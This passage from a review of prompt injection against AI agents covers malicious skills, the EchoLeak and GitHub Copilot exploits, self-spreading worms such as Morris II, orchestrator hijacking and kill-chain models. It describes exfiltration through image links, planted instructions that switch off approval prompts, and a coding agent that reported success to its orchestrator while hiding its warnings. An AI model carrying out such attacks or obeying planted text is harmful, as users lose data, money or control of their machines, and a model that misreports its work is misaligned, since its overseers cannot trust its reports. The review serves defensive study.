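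Guo and colleagues tested 12 detection tools on 3,944 malicious skills, most of which they generated and tested in an isolated environment. The best detector designed for skills caught 98.4% of those that attacked through code, but far fewer of those that attacked through instructions. Testing the tools only on skills found in circulation gave a misleading ranking. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus scanners, moved from near the bottom to the top because it recognised the dominant campaign.

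Even a careful reading of a skill's instructions may not show whether they are safe to follow, because the same instruction can be legitimate in one company and malicious in another. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a presentation skill that tells the agent to copy every edited file to a backup server. The agent should comply if the company runs the server, but complying would leak documents if an attacker runs it.

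They tested 41 ambiguous instructions of this kind and 30 that no agent should follow, such as encrypting the user's files and deleting the originals. Without any policy to guide them, agents followed the ambiguous instructions between 41% of the time (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79% (Gemini 3 Flash). These figures mix real failures with reasonable guesses. The results for the plainly harmful instructions are easier to interpret:

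| Model | Followed plainly harmful instructions |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% |

A written warning that forbade the action helped only partly. Across three models, it cut the rate for ambiguous instructions from 47% to 26%, but the rate was 44% when the attacker also controlled one sentence of the skill's description. Schmotz and colleagues suggest that the description makes the action look like a normal part of the skill before the agent applies the warning.

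Reviewing only the text would instead miss harmful scripts. Moving the harmful part of an ambiguous attack into a script raised success from 54% to 72%, often because the agent ran the script without reading it. An attacker can also split an attack between instructions that prepare a file and a script that uses it. Guo and colleagues found that no combination of existing scanners identified the connection between the two parts.

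### The confused deputy

In each of these attacks, the agent is a confused deputy, using its own legitimate permissions for someone else's purpose. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list this among attackers' main goals. For example, a stranger who can't search a user's mailbox tries to get an assistant with access to search it for them.

The mail server cannot detect the problem from the credentials. It checks whether an action *a* is among the agent's permissions:

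*a* ∈ *P*(agent)

A safer check would also cover the person whose wishes led to the action:

*a* ∈ *P*(agent) ∩ *P*(requester)

If the requester is a stranger who wrote a restaurant review, the second set contains almost nothing and the server would refuse. But the server can't identify the requester, and the agent may not be able to either, because its context mixes the user's words with other people's. The stricter check would also block some useful actions. When Priya emails to ask for the restaurant's address, the user wants the assistant to answer her using permissions she lacks.

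### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together make data theft possible: the agent reads untrusted input, has access to private data, and can send data out.

The dinner assistant meets all three. It reads reviews by strangers, it can open the user's mailbox, and it can send email. Suppose a review contains the instruction to forward the user's invoices. Removing any one condition blocks this route:

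- *No untrusted input.* The assistant reads only the calendar and a list of restaurants that the user has saved. The planted instruction never reaches it, but the user gets no new suggestions.
- *No private data.* A separate agent with no access to the mailbox reads the reviews and returns the name of a restaurant. It may obey the instruction, but it finds no invoices.
- *No way out.* The assistant can write drafts but cannot send them or open outside addresses. It may collect the invoices in a draft, where the user will see them.

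The third condition is the hardest to judge because data can leave through tools that do not seem to send anything. Opening a web page sends its address to a server, and that address can contain stolen text. A browsing tool therefore provides both untrusted input and a way to send data out. A tool that reads and sends email meets all three conditions by itself.

Memory complicates the analysis further because an instruction saved from a review on Monday could take effect on Friday, in a session that can access the mailbox but not the web. The three conditions apply only to data theft. An attacker can still make an agent with no private data delete a calendar entry or book the wrong restaurant.

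### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails, files and chats. Aim Security discovered it, and *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how it worked.

1. An outsider emailed an employee. The text addressed its instructions to the human reader and never mentioned an AI, and Microsoft's filter for injected prompts let it through.
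2. The email covered many common workplace topics, such as parental leave and training new staff. When the employee later asked Copilot about one of them, its search retrieved part of the email along with internal documents.
3. The instructions led Copilot to put the most sensitive information in its context into the address of an image. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them.
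4. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically. It would load images only from approved sites, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams service, fetched outside addresses on request. The service passed the address, with the stolen text, to the attacker's server.

Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. However, the employee did have to ask a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email. Copilot could not send email itself, so a list of its tools might have suggested that it had no way to send data out.

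Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and both companies published details on 11 June under the identifier CVE-2025-32711. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reported that Microsoft said it had fully mitigated the problem and customers did not need to do anything. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. The case is therefore evidence that the attack worked on a widely used product, but not that anyone lost data.

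Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Ravia proposes the term *LLM scope violation* for untrusted text that directs a model to trusted data elsewhere in its context. He compares it to an ordinary program that gets a more privileged one to open files for it, which is known as the confused deputy problem.

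Microsoft 365 Copilot had similar flaws before and after EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one that a researcher found in February 2024. That attack also began with an email but needed the user to click a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. In June 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) recorded another command-injection flaw that could leak information over a network.

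In the ShadowLeak attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, an email with hidden instructions led the agent to find private data in a connected Gmail account and visit a web address containing that data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the victim's own security software might never have seen the request because it came from OpenAI's servers. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

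### Code execution through GitHub Copilot

CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in Microsoft's programming assistant GitHub Copilot, let an attacker run code on a developer's computer. Copilot's agent normally asked for approval before it ran a command, but it could edit project files without asking. One of those files held the editor's settings, including an option to turn off the approval requests. Instructions planted in source code or a web page could lead the agent to turn off the requests and then run the attacker's commands with the developer's permissions.

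The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft in June 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in its August security updates. In its advisory, Microsoft classed the flaw as a command injection that allowed an unauthorised attacker to execute code. Brodt and colleagues note that attacks that execute code are specific to agents that can use a command shell, as many programming assistants can.

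EchoLeak exposed information, while this flaw could have given an attacker control of the machine. An attacker who can run commands can destroy files without sending any data out, so the three conditions are not a complete test of safety.

### Model failure or permission failure?

Some researchers attribute the problem to the model. Shahriar and colleagues conclude from several studies that safety training does not reliably carry over once a model has tools, memory and autonomy. On this view, a model that refuses to write ransomware in a chat should also refuse when a skill file contains the request, and better training could make it do so. The large differences between models support this view. In *SKILL-INJECT*, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini followed plainly harmful instructions eight times as often as Claude Haiku 4.5. Permissions alone are unlikely to explain such a difference, since GPT-5.2 and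 GPT-5.2-Codex also differed by more than a factor of two when run in the same software.

However, a low attack success rate does not always mean good judgement. In *MCPTox*, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without reasoning had the lowest rate, at 5%, but most of the failed attacks in the study failed because the model ignored the planted text, not because it recognised a threat.

The argument for blaming permissions focuses on what the developer controls. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the model as an "untrusted code generator" and advise operators to assume that it may follow any malicious instruction. Schmotz and colleagues add that a better model cannot always solve the problem, because the text of a backup instruction doesn't show who owns the server. Someone has to tell the agent, or the software around it, which destinations the company allows.

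The two product flaws support this second view. In both, the model followed planted instructions, but a different product design would have prevented the harm without changing the model. Copilot in Microsoft 365 could have worked without loading images from addresses it had written, and GitHub Copilot without permission to edit the settings that restricted it.

Permissions work less well when an attack misuses an action that the user's task requires. An email assistant must be able to send email, so a rule that allows sending will not stop a poisoned tool description from changing the recipient. The software could compare the recipient with the user's request, but if the user wrote only "tell Priya", something has to work out which address that means. If a model does this, it must do so without reading the poisoned description.

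Neither *MCPTox* nor *SKILL-INJECT* can show how much of the risk each approach would remove. *SKILL-INJECT* stated its policies in the system prompt, where the model could ignore them, and no software enforced them. A more informative experiment would run the same attacks on the same models under several sets of enforced permissions, and record both the harm done and the ordinary tasks the agent could no longer finish.

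## Spread from one agent to others, and to the people who approve its actions

Companies often divide a task among several agents that read each other's output. An attacker who misleads one agent may therefore influence others that never open the attacker's page or email.

### How a message gains authority

Suppose the office manager replaces the purchasing agent with three agents. A reader agent opens suppliers' emails, a planner decides what to do, and a payment agent sends the money. A stranger emails to say that Northgate, the furniture supplier, has a new bank account. The reader agent passes this on in a summary that leaves out the sender's address, and the planner tells the payment agent to use the new account.

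The claim entered the reader agent's context as an observation, *O*ₜ, but it arrives as part of the payment agent's task, *U*, which is the text an agent has most reason to obey. Nobody has checked the claim, and the payment agent receives only an order from the planner.

| Route between agents | What the next agent receives | Why it may trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Message | A summary or progress report | It comes from another agent on the same team |
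| Shared memory | A stored note | It looks like something the team already knows |
| Repository | Code or an instruction file | It belongs to a project the user works on |
| Delegation | A task | Carrying out such tasks is the agent's job |

*AgentWorm* (2026) attributes the problem to a "flat context trust model", in which an agent can mistake an attacker's directives for legitimate coordination updates.

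### Hijacking the orchestrator

In many systems, an *orchestrator* agent assigns work to sub-agents and uses their reports to choose the next step. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) exploited these reports in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. They made a web page or file look like an error message, with instructions to run some code in order to see the content. A sub-agent reported the error, and the orchestrator told another sub-agent to run the code. Triedman and colleagues call this laundering, because the attacker's request reached the orchestrator as a trusted agent's report.

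The sub-agents' caution did not always prevent this. In several runs, a coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but told the orchestrator only that it had succeeded. The orchestrator then ordered it to run the code.

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks with up to four models from OpenAI and Google. They counted an attack as successful if the system tried to run a script that would give the attacker control of the computer. These are the results for attacks that began with a web page:

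| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | Range across models | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 33–88% | 58% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 38–98% | 64% |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73% | 60–100% | 58% |
| Crew AI, default | 62% | 43–62% | 53% |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 2–90% | 45% |

Standard injection phrases worked in at most 1% of runs. Pasquini and colleagues found a similar contrast between a false diagnosis and open commands. Triedman and colleagues treat their attack as distinct from indirect prompt injection, although it fits the usual definition.

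Franklin and colleagues cite this experiment for a success rate of "58–90% depending on the orchestrator". They use it as early evidence for *sub-agent spawning traps*, in which an attacker makes an orchestrator launch a new sub-agent with instructions the attacker wrote. For example, an attacker might put a request for a dedicated reviewer in a code repository, along with the reviewer's instructions. The reviewer would have the parent system's permissions and could approve the attacker's code.

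The 58–90% range covers only GPT-4o. The published averages across models run from 45 to 64%, but they are doubtful because the Round Robin average is lower than every individual model's result. More importantly, the experiment rerouted work among existing agents and did not launch any sub-agent defined by the attacker. The figures therefore show that false reports can hijack an orchestrator, but they don't measure how often sub-agent spawning succeeds. Franklin and colleagues say the mechanism needs further work.

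### When an infection grows or dies out

An attack spreads by itself if each compromised agent passes the attacker's text on to others. The expected number of new infections per compromised agent is

*R* = *c* × *p*

where *c* is the number of uninfected agents that it contacts before someone cleans it, and *p* is the probability that a contact produces another agent that can spread the infection.

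Suppose each infected email assistant writes to 10 people who use the same product, and each message has a 20% chance of infecting the recipient's assistant. Each infected assistant then infects an average of two others (*R* = 10 × 0.2 = 2). The expected number of new infections doubles with each generation (2, 4, 8, 16, 32), so after five generations the expected total is 63, including the first.

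If the assistant writes to only 4 such people, *R* = 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. Each generation is then smaller on average than the one before, and the expected total number of infections, including the first, never exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5.

This calculation assumes that every infected agent has the same *c* and *p*, that infections are independent, and that there are always new agents to infect. In practice, growth slows as more of the agents contacted are already infected. *R* is also an average. With 10 contacts and a 20% chance of infecting each, the first assistant has an 11% chance of infecting nobody, and about one outbreak in six dies out by chance even though *R* is 2.

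### Morris II

Greshake and colleagues mocked up a self-spreading email in 2023. Their test assistant read it, looked up the user's contacts and prepared a copy for each one. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built and measured a worm named Morris II, after the Morris worm that spread across the internet in 1988.

Morris II targets email assistants that store incoming messages and search them when drafting new ones. The attacker sends an email containing a prompt that instructs the model to copy the prompt into its output and add private information from other emails. When the assistant retrieves this email for a draft, the draft includes the prompt and the private information. If the user sends the draft, the recipient's assistant stores the prompt and can repeat the process. The private information goes to the recipients of these emails, not to the attacker.

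In the original version of their study, Cohen and colleagues also demonstrated a faster kind of spread using an image attachment. The model's output led the application to forward the message immediately, rather than after a later search.

The main measurements used Gemini 1.5 Flash and mailboxes for 20 Enron employees, each containing 100 real emails plus the worm. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails to help reply to a message or expand a draft, the full attack succeeded about 20% of the time. At that rate, the worm needs more than five emails to uninfected users of a vulnerable assistant for *R* to exceed 1.

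However, the setup made it easier for the worm to spread. Twenty emails were a fifth of each mailbox but would be a tiny part of most real ones. The worm also began with an encyclopaedia paragraph about Enron, which helped it match the employees' mail. In a separate test, where the search returned 70% of the mailbox, it found the worm 77% of the time with this opening but only 20% with a general greeting. The experiment also treated every draft as a sent email, although a user who read the draft might well have deleted the copied instructions from its text. But Cohen and colleagues counted only exact copies, which may have understated the worm's success, since an altered copy might also spread.

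They also tested whether the text would survive repeated copying along a chain of 20 employees. Copying and data collection succeeded more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh step, then fell to between 40 and 80% by the twentieth. The worm was in the context at every step, so the test did not account for the chance that the search would miss it.

Cohen and colleagues call Morris II "zero-click", the term Ravia used for EchoLeak, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the application must still store, retrieve and process the email automatically. All the tests took place in a laboratory, so they show that such a worm is feasible, not that one has spread through public email systems. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reproduced the attack on Falcon3, an open model released in December 2024, so the weakness was not confined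 to the models Cohen and colleagues tested.

### Prompt Infection

Morris II spreads between different users' assistants. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, studied spread within one application, where the first agent reads an outside document and passes its work along a line of other agents. The planted text tells each agent to abandon its role, perform a task suited to its tools and pass the text on. Stealing data, for example, requires one agent to read the document, another to fetch private records and a third to write code that sends them out.

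When agents saw only part of the conversation history, text that did not copy itself rarely compromised more than two of them. Self-copying text could compromise more, though its success rate was about 20% lower than when every agent saw the full history. Copying was less useful with full history, where non-copying text did slightly better in data theft involving more than three agents, probably because copying was another task the agents could get wrong.

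GPT-4o was more vulnerable overall than the older GPT-3.5. It was better at ignoring the planted text, but when it followed the text, it carried out the attack more reliably. When attacks on GPT-3.5 failed, the model had often copied the planted text badly or made some other mistake, so, as in WASP, a model's lack of skill sometimes protected its user.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, with one agent infected at the start. Each agent stored its conversations and retrieved three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a model had rated them.

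In one version, the planted text also manipulated the importance rating. GPT-4o then rated it 10 out of 10. The text reached every agent in a town of 10 after about 5 turns, and every agent in a town of 50 after about 11. Without the manipulation, GPT-4o rated the text 1.9, other memories displaced it, and the infection died out after 3 turns. The agents met equally often in both versions, so the difference came from *p*, the chance that a meeting spread the infection. The simulation began by overriding the first agent's system instructions, which an outsider normally cannot do.

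Lee and Tiwari put the sender's name before every message to test whether agents would resist text they knew came from another agent. This label alone lowered the attack's success rate by only 5%, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that style matters more than labels.

### Later worms and measurements

AgentHopper (2025) demonstrated spread between coding agents. Brodt and colleagues report that it used git repositories, the shared folders where programmers keep code and its history, to persist and to spread. A coding agent that reads planted text in one project can copy it into other projects, and the agents of colleagues who download those projects may then read it. Here *c* depends on how many projects an agent can change and how many other agents work on them. Security researchers call this kind of movement from one compromised system to others *lateral movement*.

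Two studies from 2026 tested worms on agent software that people use. *AgentWorm* describes a full attack in one large agent ecosystem, from the first infection to lasting control and spread over several steps. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* describes a worm that moved between different agent frameworks through stored files, with no human action. Both studies make it less likely that such worms work only in applications written for an experiment. But these are research demonstrations, and they do not show that either worm has spread among the public's agents.

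Morris II and its successors spread through text that agents are supposed to read. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a different threat, a worm that breaks into computers across a network with the help of a language model.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents. Injections succeeded 31.2% of the time without the paper's four architectural defences and 4.2% of the time with them. Using these rates as *p* would require knowing how often a successful injection produced an agent that infected others.

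### Payloads split into harmless-looking pieces

An attacker might avoid detection by dividing a payload among several sources. Suppose one of the team's agents reads an email saying that Northgate's invoices now qualify for fast payment. Another reads a document saying that fast payments do not need the manager's approval, and a third finds a web page with a new account number. A filter could reasonably accept each text on its own, but the planner may combine them and conclude that it should pay the new account without asking the manager.

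Franklin and colleagues call this a *compositional fragment trap* and describe it as "more hypothetical" than the other attacks. In the backdoor experiments they cite, the model responded only when several separate keys appeared together. Those results may not carry over to ordinary models, because a backdoor has to be built in beforehand. Without one, the combined text would have to change the model's behavior on its own, and one missing fragment could make the attack fail. An experiment on a working team of agents could measure how often all the fragments reach the same context and whether the agents act on them.

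### When many agents react to the same signal

An attacker may be able to cause widespread harm without compromising any agent. Suppose thousands of trading agents use the same model, and someone publishes a false report that a company is in trouble. Many of the agents sell, the price falls, and other agents treat the fall as a reason to sell.

If each 1% fall triggers sales that lower the price by another *g*%, an initial fall of *F* eventually becomes

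*F* ÷ (1 − *g*)

as long as *g* is below 1. An initial fall of 2% becomes 4% when *g* is 0.5 and 20% when *g* is 0.9. At 1 or above, the fall continues until something else stops it, such as new buyers or a halt in trading. The threshold is the same as for *R*, but what passes between the agents is a price rather than an instruction. Agents that react alike push *g* up, while a mixture of strategies lowers it because some traders will buy.

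The false report is Franklin and colleagues' own scenario, and they do not cite a case in which it happened to language-model agents. Their closest precedent is the Flash Crash of 2010, when one large automated sell order set off rapid trading among older kinds of algorithm. They discuss several other group effects, with evidence of very different strength:

| Effect | Closest evidence they cite | Demonstrated on language-model agents? |
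|---|---|---|
| One planted image spreads through a large population | A 2024 simulation by Gu and colleagues, in which it reached almost every agent | Yes, in simulation |
| Fake agents push a group to a wrong conclusion | Experiments with simulated agents | Yes, in experiments |
| A false report starts a market cascade | The Flash Crash | No, conjecture |
| A planted signal sends many agents after the same resource | Game theory and simpler learning agents | No, conjecture |
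| A planted signal helps agents keep prices high | Pricing algorithms that learned to do this without an attacker | No, conjecture |

Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues found the same imbalance in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a review of 66 studies. They examined the 22 that had tested real attacks and published materials such as code or data. Most of this evidence came from single agents, and less of it covered complex groups, system-wide effects and interactions between people and agents. Baek and colleagues caution that this describes only the studies they selected.

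### The person who approves the action

Many systems ask a person to approve risky actions, but that person often depends on the agent's account of them. A compromised agent could describe a harmful payment as routine. It could also send so many approval requests that the person stops reading them, which Franklin and colleagues call "approval fatigue". They add that people tend to trust automated systems too readily, which is known as automation bias.

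These weaknesses in people are well established, but there is little evidence that attackers can exploit them through an agent. Franklin and colleagues describe the subject as "largely unexplored", and the ransomware incident they cite involved advice to users rather than requests for approval. Pasquini and colleagues did not measure whether human reviewers would have accepted their agents' false diagnoses. In Triedman and colleagues' work, the orchestrator that missed the coding agent's warnings was another model, so the results do not show whether a person would have missed them too.

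A direct test would give people a mix of safe and harmful requests, vary the number of requests and the accuracy of the agent's summaries, and count how many harmful actions people approved. It would also need to count the safe actions they rejected, because a reviewer who refuses everything would stop every attack but make the agent useless.

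## Kill chain models: how the attacks are put in sequence

An attacker can combine the methods described so far. A single email could mislead an agent, leave a note in its memory and cause a fraudulent payment a week later. A *kill chain* divides such an attack into ordered stages so defenders can work out where to stop it. Network security borrowed the idea from the military, and researchers have published several versions for AI agents.

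### Lockheed Martin's kill chain

US military doctrine describes an attack on a target in six steps: find, fix (establish its location), track, target, engage and assess. The steps form a chain because a failure at any one of them interrupts the whole process. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, applied this idea to well-funded groups that spend years trying to steal secrets from computer networks. All three worked for the American defence company Lockheed Martin. They divided a break-in into seven stages:

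1. *Reconnaissance.* The attacker researches targets, for example by collecting email addresses from conference proceedings.
2. *Weaponisation.* The attacker builds malicious code into a file, such as a PDF.
3. *Delivery.* The file reaches the target, often by email, website or USB drive.
4. *Exploitation.* The code runs, usually through a software flaw, though the attacker may simply trick a user into running it.
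5. *Installation.* The code sets up a back door that gives the attacker lasting access.
6. *Command and control.* The infected computer contacts the attacker's server, and the attacker operates it from there.
7. *Actions on objectives.* The attacker steals data, damages something or moves on to other computers.

The attacker reaches their goal only at the last stage, so Hutchins and colleagues argued that stopping any one stage defeats the attempt. They recommended listing the ways to detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive or destroy an attack at each stage. At the exploitation stage, for instance, monitoring software may detect the malicious code, while a patch removes the flaw that the code exploits.

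Defenders can also learn from the stages that an attacker completed. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by the same attacker. In December, the defenders block the delivery of a file and discover a previously unknown exploit in it. In March, the attacker gets past the early defences with a new file and a new means of delivery, but a defence at another stage still works. By June, the defenders have defences at every stage from weaponisation to command and control.

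Lockheed Martin used the kill chain model against an intruder in 2011. According to Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013), the intruder had valid credentials, and staff at first mistook the intruder for a new colleague. Checking the credentials alone would have found nothing wrong, as with a confused deputy.

The model also suits prompt injection because it does not assume that every break-in results from a fixable flaw. Hutchins and colleagues rejected that assumption because the attackers they studied used flaws that had no patch. Prompt injection has no reliable fix either, so defenders have to plan for attacks that get in.

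### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues use the term *promptware* for prompts that behave like malware inside an application built on a language model. They argue that the usual comparison with SQL injection understates the danger, because an injected prompt can use any tool or permission the application has, while SQL injection mostly affects a database. Their kill chain has seven stages, like Lockheed Martin's, but only some of the stages match.

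| Stage | Input | What happens | Output | Does the attack need it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Content that the attacker can write, such as an email | The application loads it into the model's context | The attacker's text is in the context | Always |
| Privilege escalation | The attacker's text, and an action that the model would refuse | A jailbreak overcomes the model's training or its developer's instructions | The model is willing to act | Only if it would otherwise refuse |
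| Reconnaissance | Whatever the context reveals about files, tools and storage | The model looks for things that the attack could use | The information needed to choose the next step | Only if the attacker did not plan for a particular application |
| Persistence | The attacker's text, and a store that the agent uses | The text enters the agent's memory, or stays in a document, email or invitation | The text can return in later sessions | Only for command and control, or for a lasting effect |
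| Command and control | A stored instruction, and access to the internet | The agent keeps fetching new instructions | The attacker can change what the agent does | No |
| Lateral movement | A link from the compromised agent to other agents, users or programs | The agent passes on the text or sets off actions elsewhere | The attack reaches more systems | No |
| Actions on objective | The agent's permissions | The agent does what the attacker wanted | Stolen data, a false payment or running code, for example | Always, if the attack is to do harm |

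Suppose the purchasing agent reads the office's email, keeps notes, browses the web and pays suppliers. Its developer has instructed it never to change a supplier's bank details. An attack that used every stage might go like this:

- *Initial access.* The attacker emails a delivery notice that also contains instructions, and the agent reads it while looking for invoices.
- *Privilege escalation.* The email presents new bank details as a fraud-prevention measure, and the agent sets aside the developer's rule.
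- *Reconnaissance.* The agent examines its tools and finds that it can make payments and save notes.
- *Persistence.* It saves a note to consult a certain web page before every order.
- *Command and control.* The page contains nothing of interest for three weeks. Then the attacker adds an account number.
- *Lateral movement.* The agent copies the note into a message to another office's agent.
- *Actions on objective.* It pays the next invoice into the attacker's account.

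A simpler attack could succeed with only the first and last stages. If the developer had set no rule about bank details, the attacker could request the change in the email and the agent might make it at once. Brodt and colleagues accept that initial access may be enough when the model would normally perform the requested action.

Some versions of the traditional kill chain include a separate stage for evading detection. Brodt and colleagues instead treat evasion as part of the other stages, since an attacker may need to hide text from a person when the text enters the system and from a filter when the agent saves it.

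The promptware kill chain also has a gap between its first two stages. Initial access ends when the attacker's text is in the context, and privilege escalation covers only getting past the model's refusals. But a model can ignore planted text without refusing anything, as agents often did in Ye and colleagues' experiments. No stage covers getting the model to act on the text, although many attacks fail at that point.

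### Why reconnaissance comes after entry

In Lockheed Martin's model, the attacker researches the target before breaking in, whereas in the promptware model the compromised application does this research after the break-in. Someone who plants text on a public web page may not know which agents will read it or what tools they have. But once an agent reads the text, its context also contains its tool descriptions and some of its user's data. The planted text can direct the model to look through these and choose a suitable next step.

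The model uses what it finds to continue the attack, so this kind of reconnaissance can work without a connection to the attacker. The reconnaissance depends on the model's ability to reason about its surroundings, so a more capable model may do it better.

Attackers can also study an application before entry, so NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* (2025) puts reconnaissance first. In this stage, the attacker reads the documentation, provokes error messages and tries different inputs to find out which data sources, tools and safeguards the application uses.

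The two models use "reconnaissance" for different activities. Brodt and colleagues say that an attack in the promptware model needs no reconnaissance stage if the attacker designed the prompt for a particular application. But the attacker may have spent weeks studying that application beforehand, which is reconnaissance in NVIDIA's model. Defenders may be able to see some of this earlier research, because an attacker who tests the live system leaves unusual requests in its logs.

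### Why command and control needs persistence

If the attacker's text disappears when a task ends, the agent has no reason to ask for further orders. The attacker needs an instruction that remains after the task and sends the agent back to something the attacker can edit. In the example, the note in the agent's memory stays the same, and the attacker changes the orders by editing the web page.

The agent must also be able to fetch content from the internet. Blocking that access would cut off this channel even if the note remained in memory.

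An attack can persist without command and control, for example when an agent saves a false note that the manager has approved a supplier. However, the note's effect is fixed from then on, so the attacker cannot correct a mistake or choose a new target.

Whether command and control depends on persistence is partly a matter of definition. Brodt and colleagues describe persistence as influence that lasts across sessions, but they also count a case where the influence lasted for only one session. Command and control needs the attacker's influence to last from one fetch of instructions to the next. This does not always require long-term memory, because an agent on a long task could fetch several sets of instructions in one session.

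An attacker who can make an agent run code can also install ordinary malware with its own connection to a server. Brodt and colleagues do not count this as command and control within promptware, because the channel no longer runs through the model. They point out that running code in this way can start a new, traditional kill chain.

### Other ways to divide an attack

NVIDIA's kill chain has five stages: *recon*, *poison* (placing malicious input where the application will process it), *hijack* (getting the model to process that input and produce output that serves the attacker), *persist* and *impact*. It separates the arrival of the text from the model acting on it, a distinction missing from the promptware kill chain. In a loop called *iterate/pivot*, the attacker poisons more data, rewrites the agent's goals or sends new instructions. NVIDIA reserves this loop for agents that make their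 own plans. NVIDIA's worked example, a program that searches a document store and writes an answer, follows a fixed procedure and never enters the loop.

*The Agentic Kill Chain* (Piccardo, Italiano and Martino, 2026) divides an attack into four stages, based on the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a model of decision-making from military strategy. The attacker first corrupts what the agent observes (*semantic infection*), then how it interprets the situation and decides what to do (*cognitive compromise*). The attack then spreads to other agents (*agency propagation*) and finally causes lasting harm (*systemic execution*).

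The model does not match the loop exactly. Piccardo and colleagues combine "orient" and "decide" and add a final step for the impact. They also use "act" only for dealings with other agents, so an agent that sends money without involving another agent would skip that stage.

However, they define when each stage has succeeded, which makes their model easier to test. Cognitive compromise succeeds when the agent commits to a plan that serves the attacker, and agency propagation succeeds when the attacker influences a second agent. They define semantic infection less consistently. They first require the planted text to affect the model's output, but in their worked example they count the stage as complete when the text enters the context.

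In that example, an AI travel agent receives a planted email about a conference and ends up causing a cryptocurrency transfer through two other agents. Piccardo and colleagues say the example validates their model, but they made up the scenario themselves, so it shows that the model can describe such an attack, not that the attack works or that the stages help anyone stop it.

Truong-Le and colleagues describe a lifecycle of six stages in *Agents of Chaos*. An attacker inserts malicious content (*insertion*), and the agent later comes across it (*exposure and selection*). The agent treats the content as an instruction, as evidence or as coming from an authority (*interpretation and planning*), and the content then causes an action (*activation and action*). Its influence may last or spread (*persistence and propagation*). The defender carries out the last stage, *detection, containment and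 recovery*. Separating insertion from activation helps describe attacks that use poisoned tools and memories, which can sit unused for weeks.

The table shows where each model places the parts of an agent that earlier attacks targeted, and three other features of an attack.

| | Brodt and colleagues | NVIDIA | Piccardo and colleagues | Truong-Le and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | 7 | 5, plus a loop | 4 | 6 |
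| Perception | Initial access | Poison, then hijack | Semantic infection | Insertion; exposure and selection |
| Goals | No separate stage | Hijack; iterate/pivot | Cognitive compromise | Interpretation and planning |
| Memory | Persistence | Persist | Semantic infection for document stores; cognitive compromise for the agent's own memory | Persistence and propagation |
| Actions | Actions on objective | Hijack for the tool call; impact for its effect | Systemic execution | Activation and action |
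| Spread | Lateral movement | Iterate/pivot | Agency propagation | Persistence and propagation |
| Continuing orders from the attacker | Command and control | Iterate/pivot | No separate stage | No separate stage |
| Attacker's research | After entry | Before entry | No separate stage | No separate stage |

The models differ most in how they handle goals. Suppose a fake laboratory ranking leads the purchasing agent to choose the wrong chair. In the promptware model, false text enters the context and a bad purchase follows, with no stage in between to explain it, because the agent didn't refuse, search for or save anything. The other three models describe this attack better because each has a stage where the agent's reasoning goes wrong.

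The promptware kill chain gives more detail on attackers who keep control of an agent and move on to others. It treats persistence, command and control, and lateral movement as separate stages. Truong-Le and colleagues combine persistence with spread, and NVIDIA puts both spread and new commands in its loop. A defender might want to separate these stages because they need different defenses. For example, deleting a poisoned note ends its persistence in one agent but does not remove copies that have already reached others.

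No published test compares how well the four models help people find or stop attacks. A company could reasonably choose the model that matches its system, such as NVIDIA's for a document-search application or the promptware model for agents that share messages and memories.

### How the stages affect the odds

As with memory poisoning, an attack's overall chance of success, *P*, is the product of its chances at each stage. Suppose an attacker emails the purchasing agent false bank details for Northgate. The email enters the agent's context with a probability of 0.6. The agent then accepts the details with a probability of 0.5, saves them with a probability of 0.4 and uses them for a later payment with a probability of 0.5. For each attempt,

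*P* = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06

A success rate of 6% may sound low, but the attacker can send more emails. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is

1 − (1 − 0.06)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

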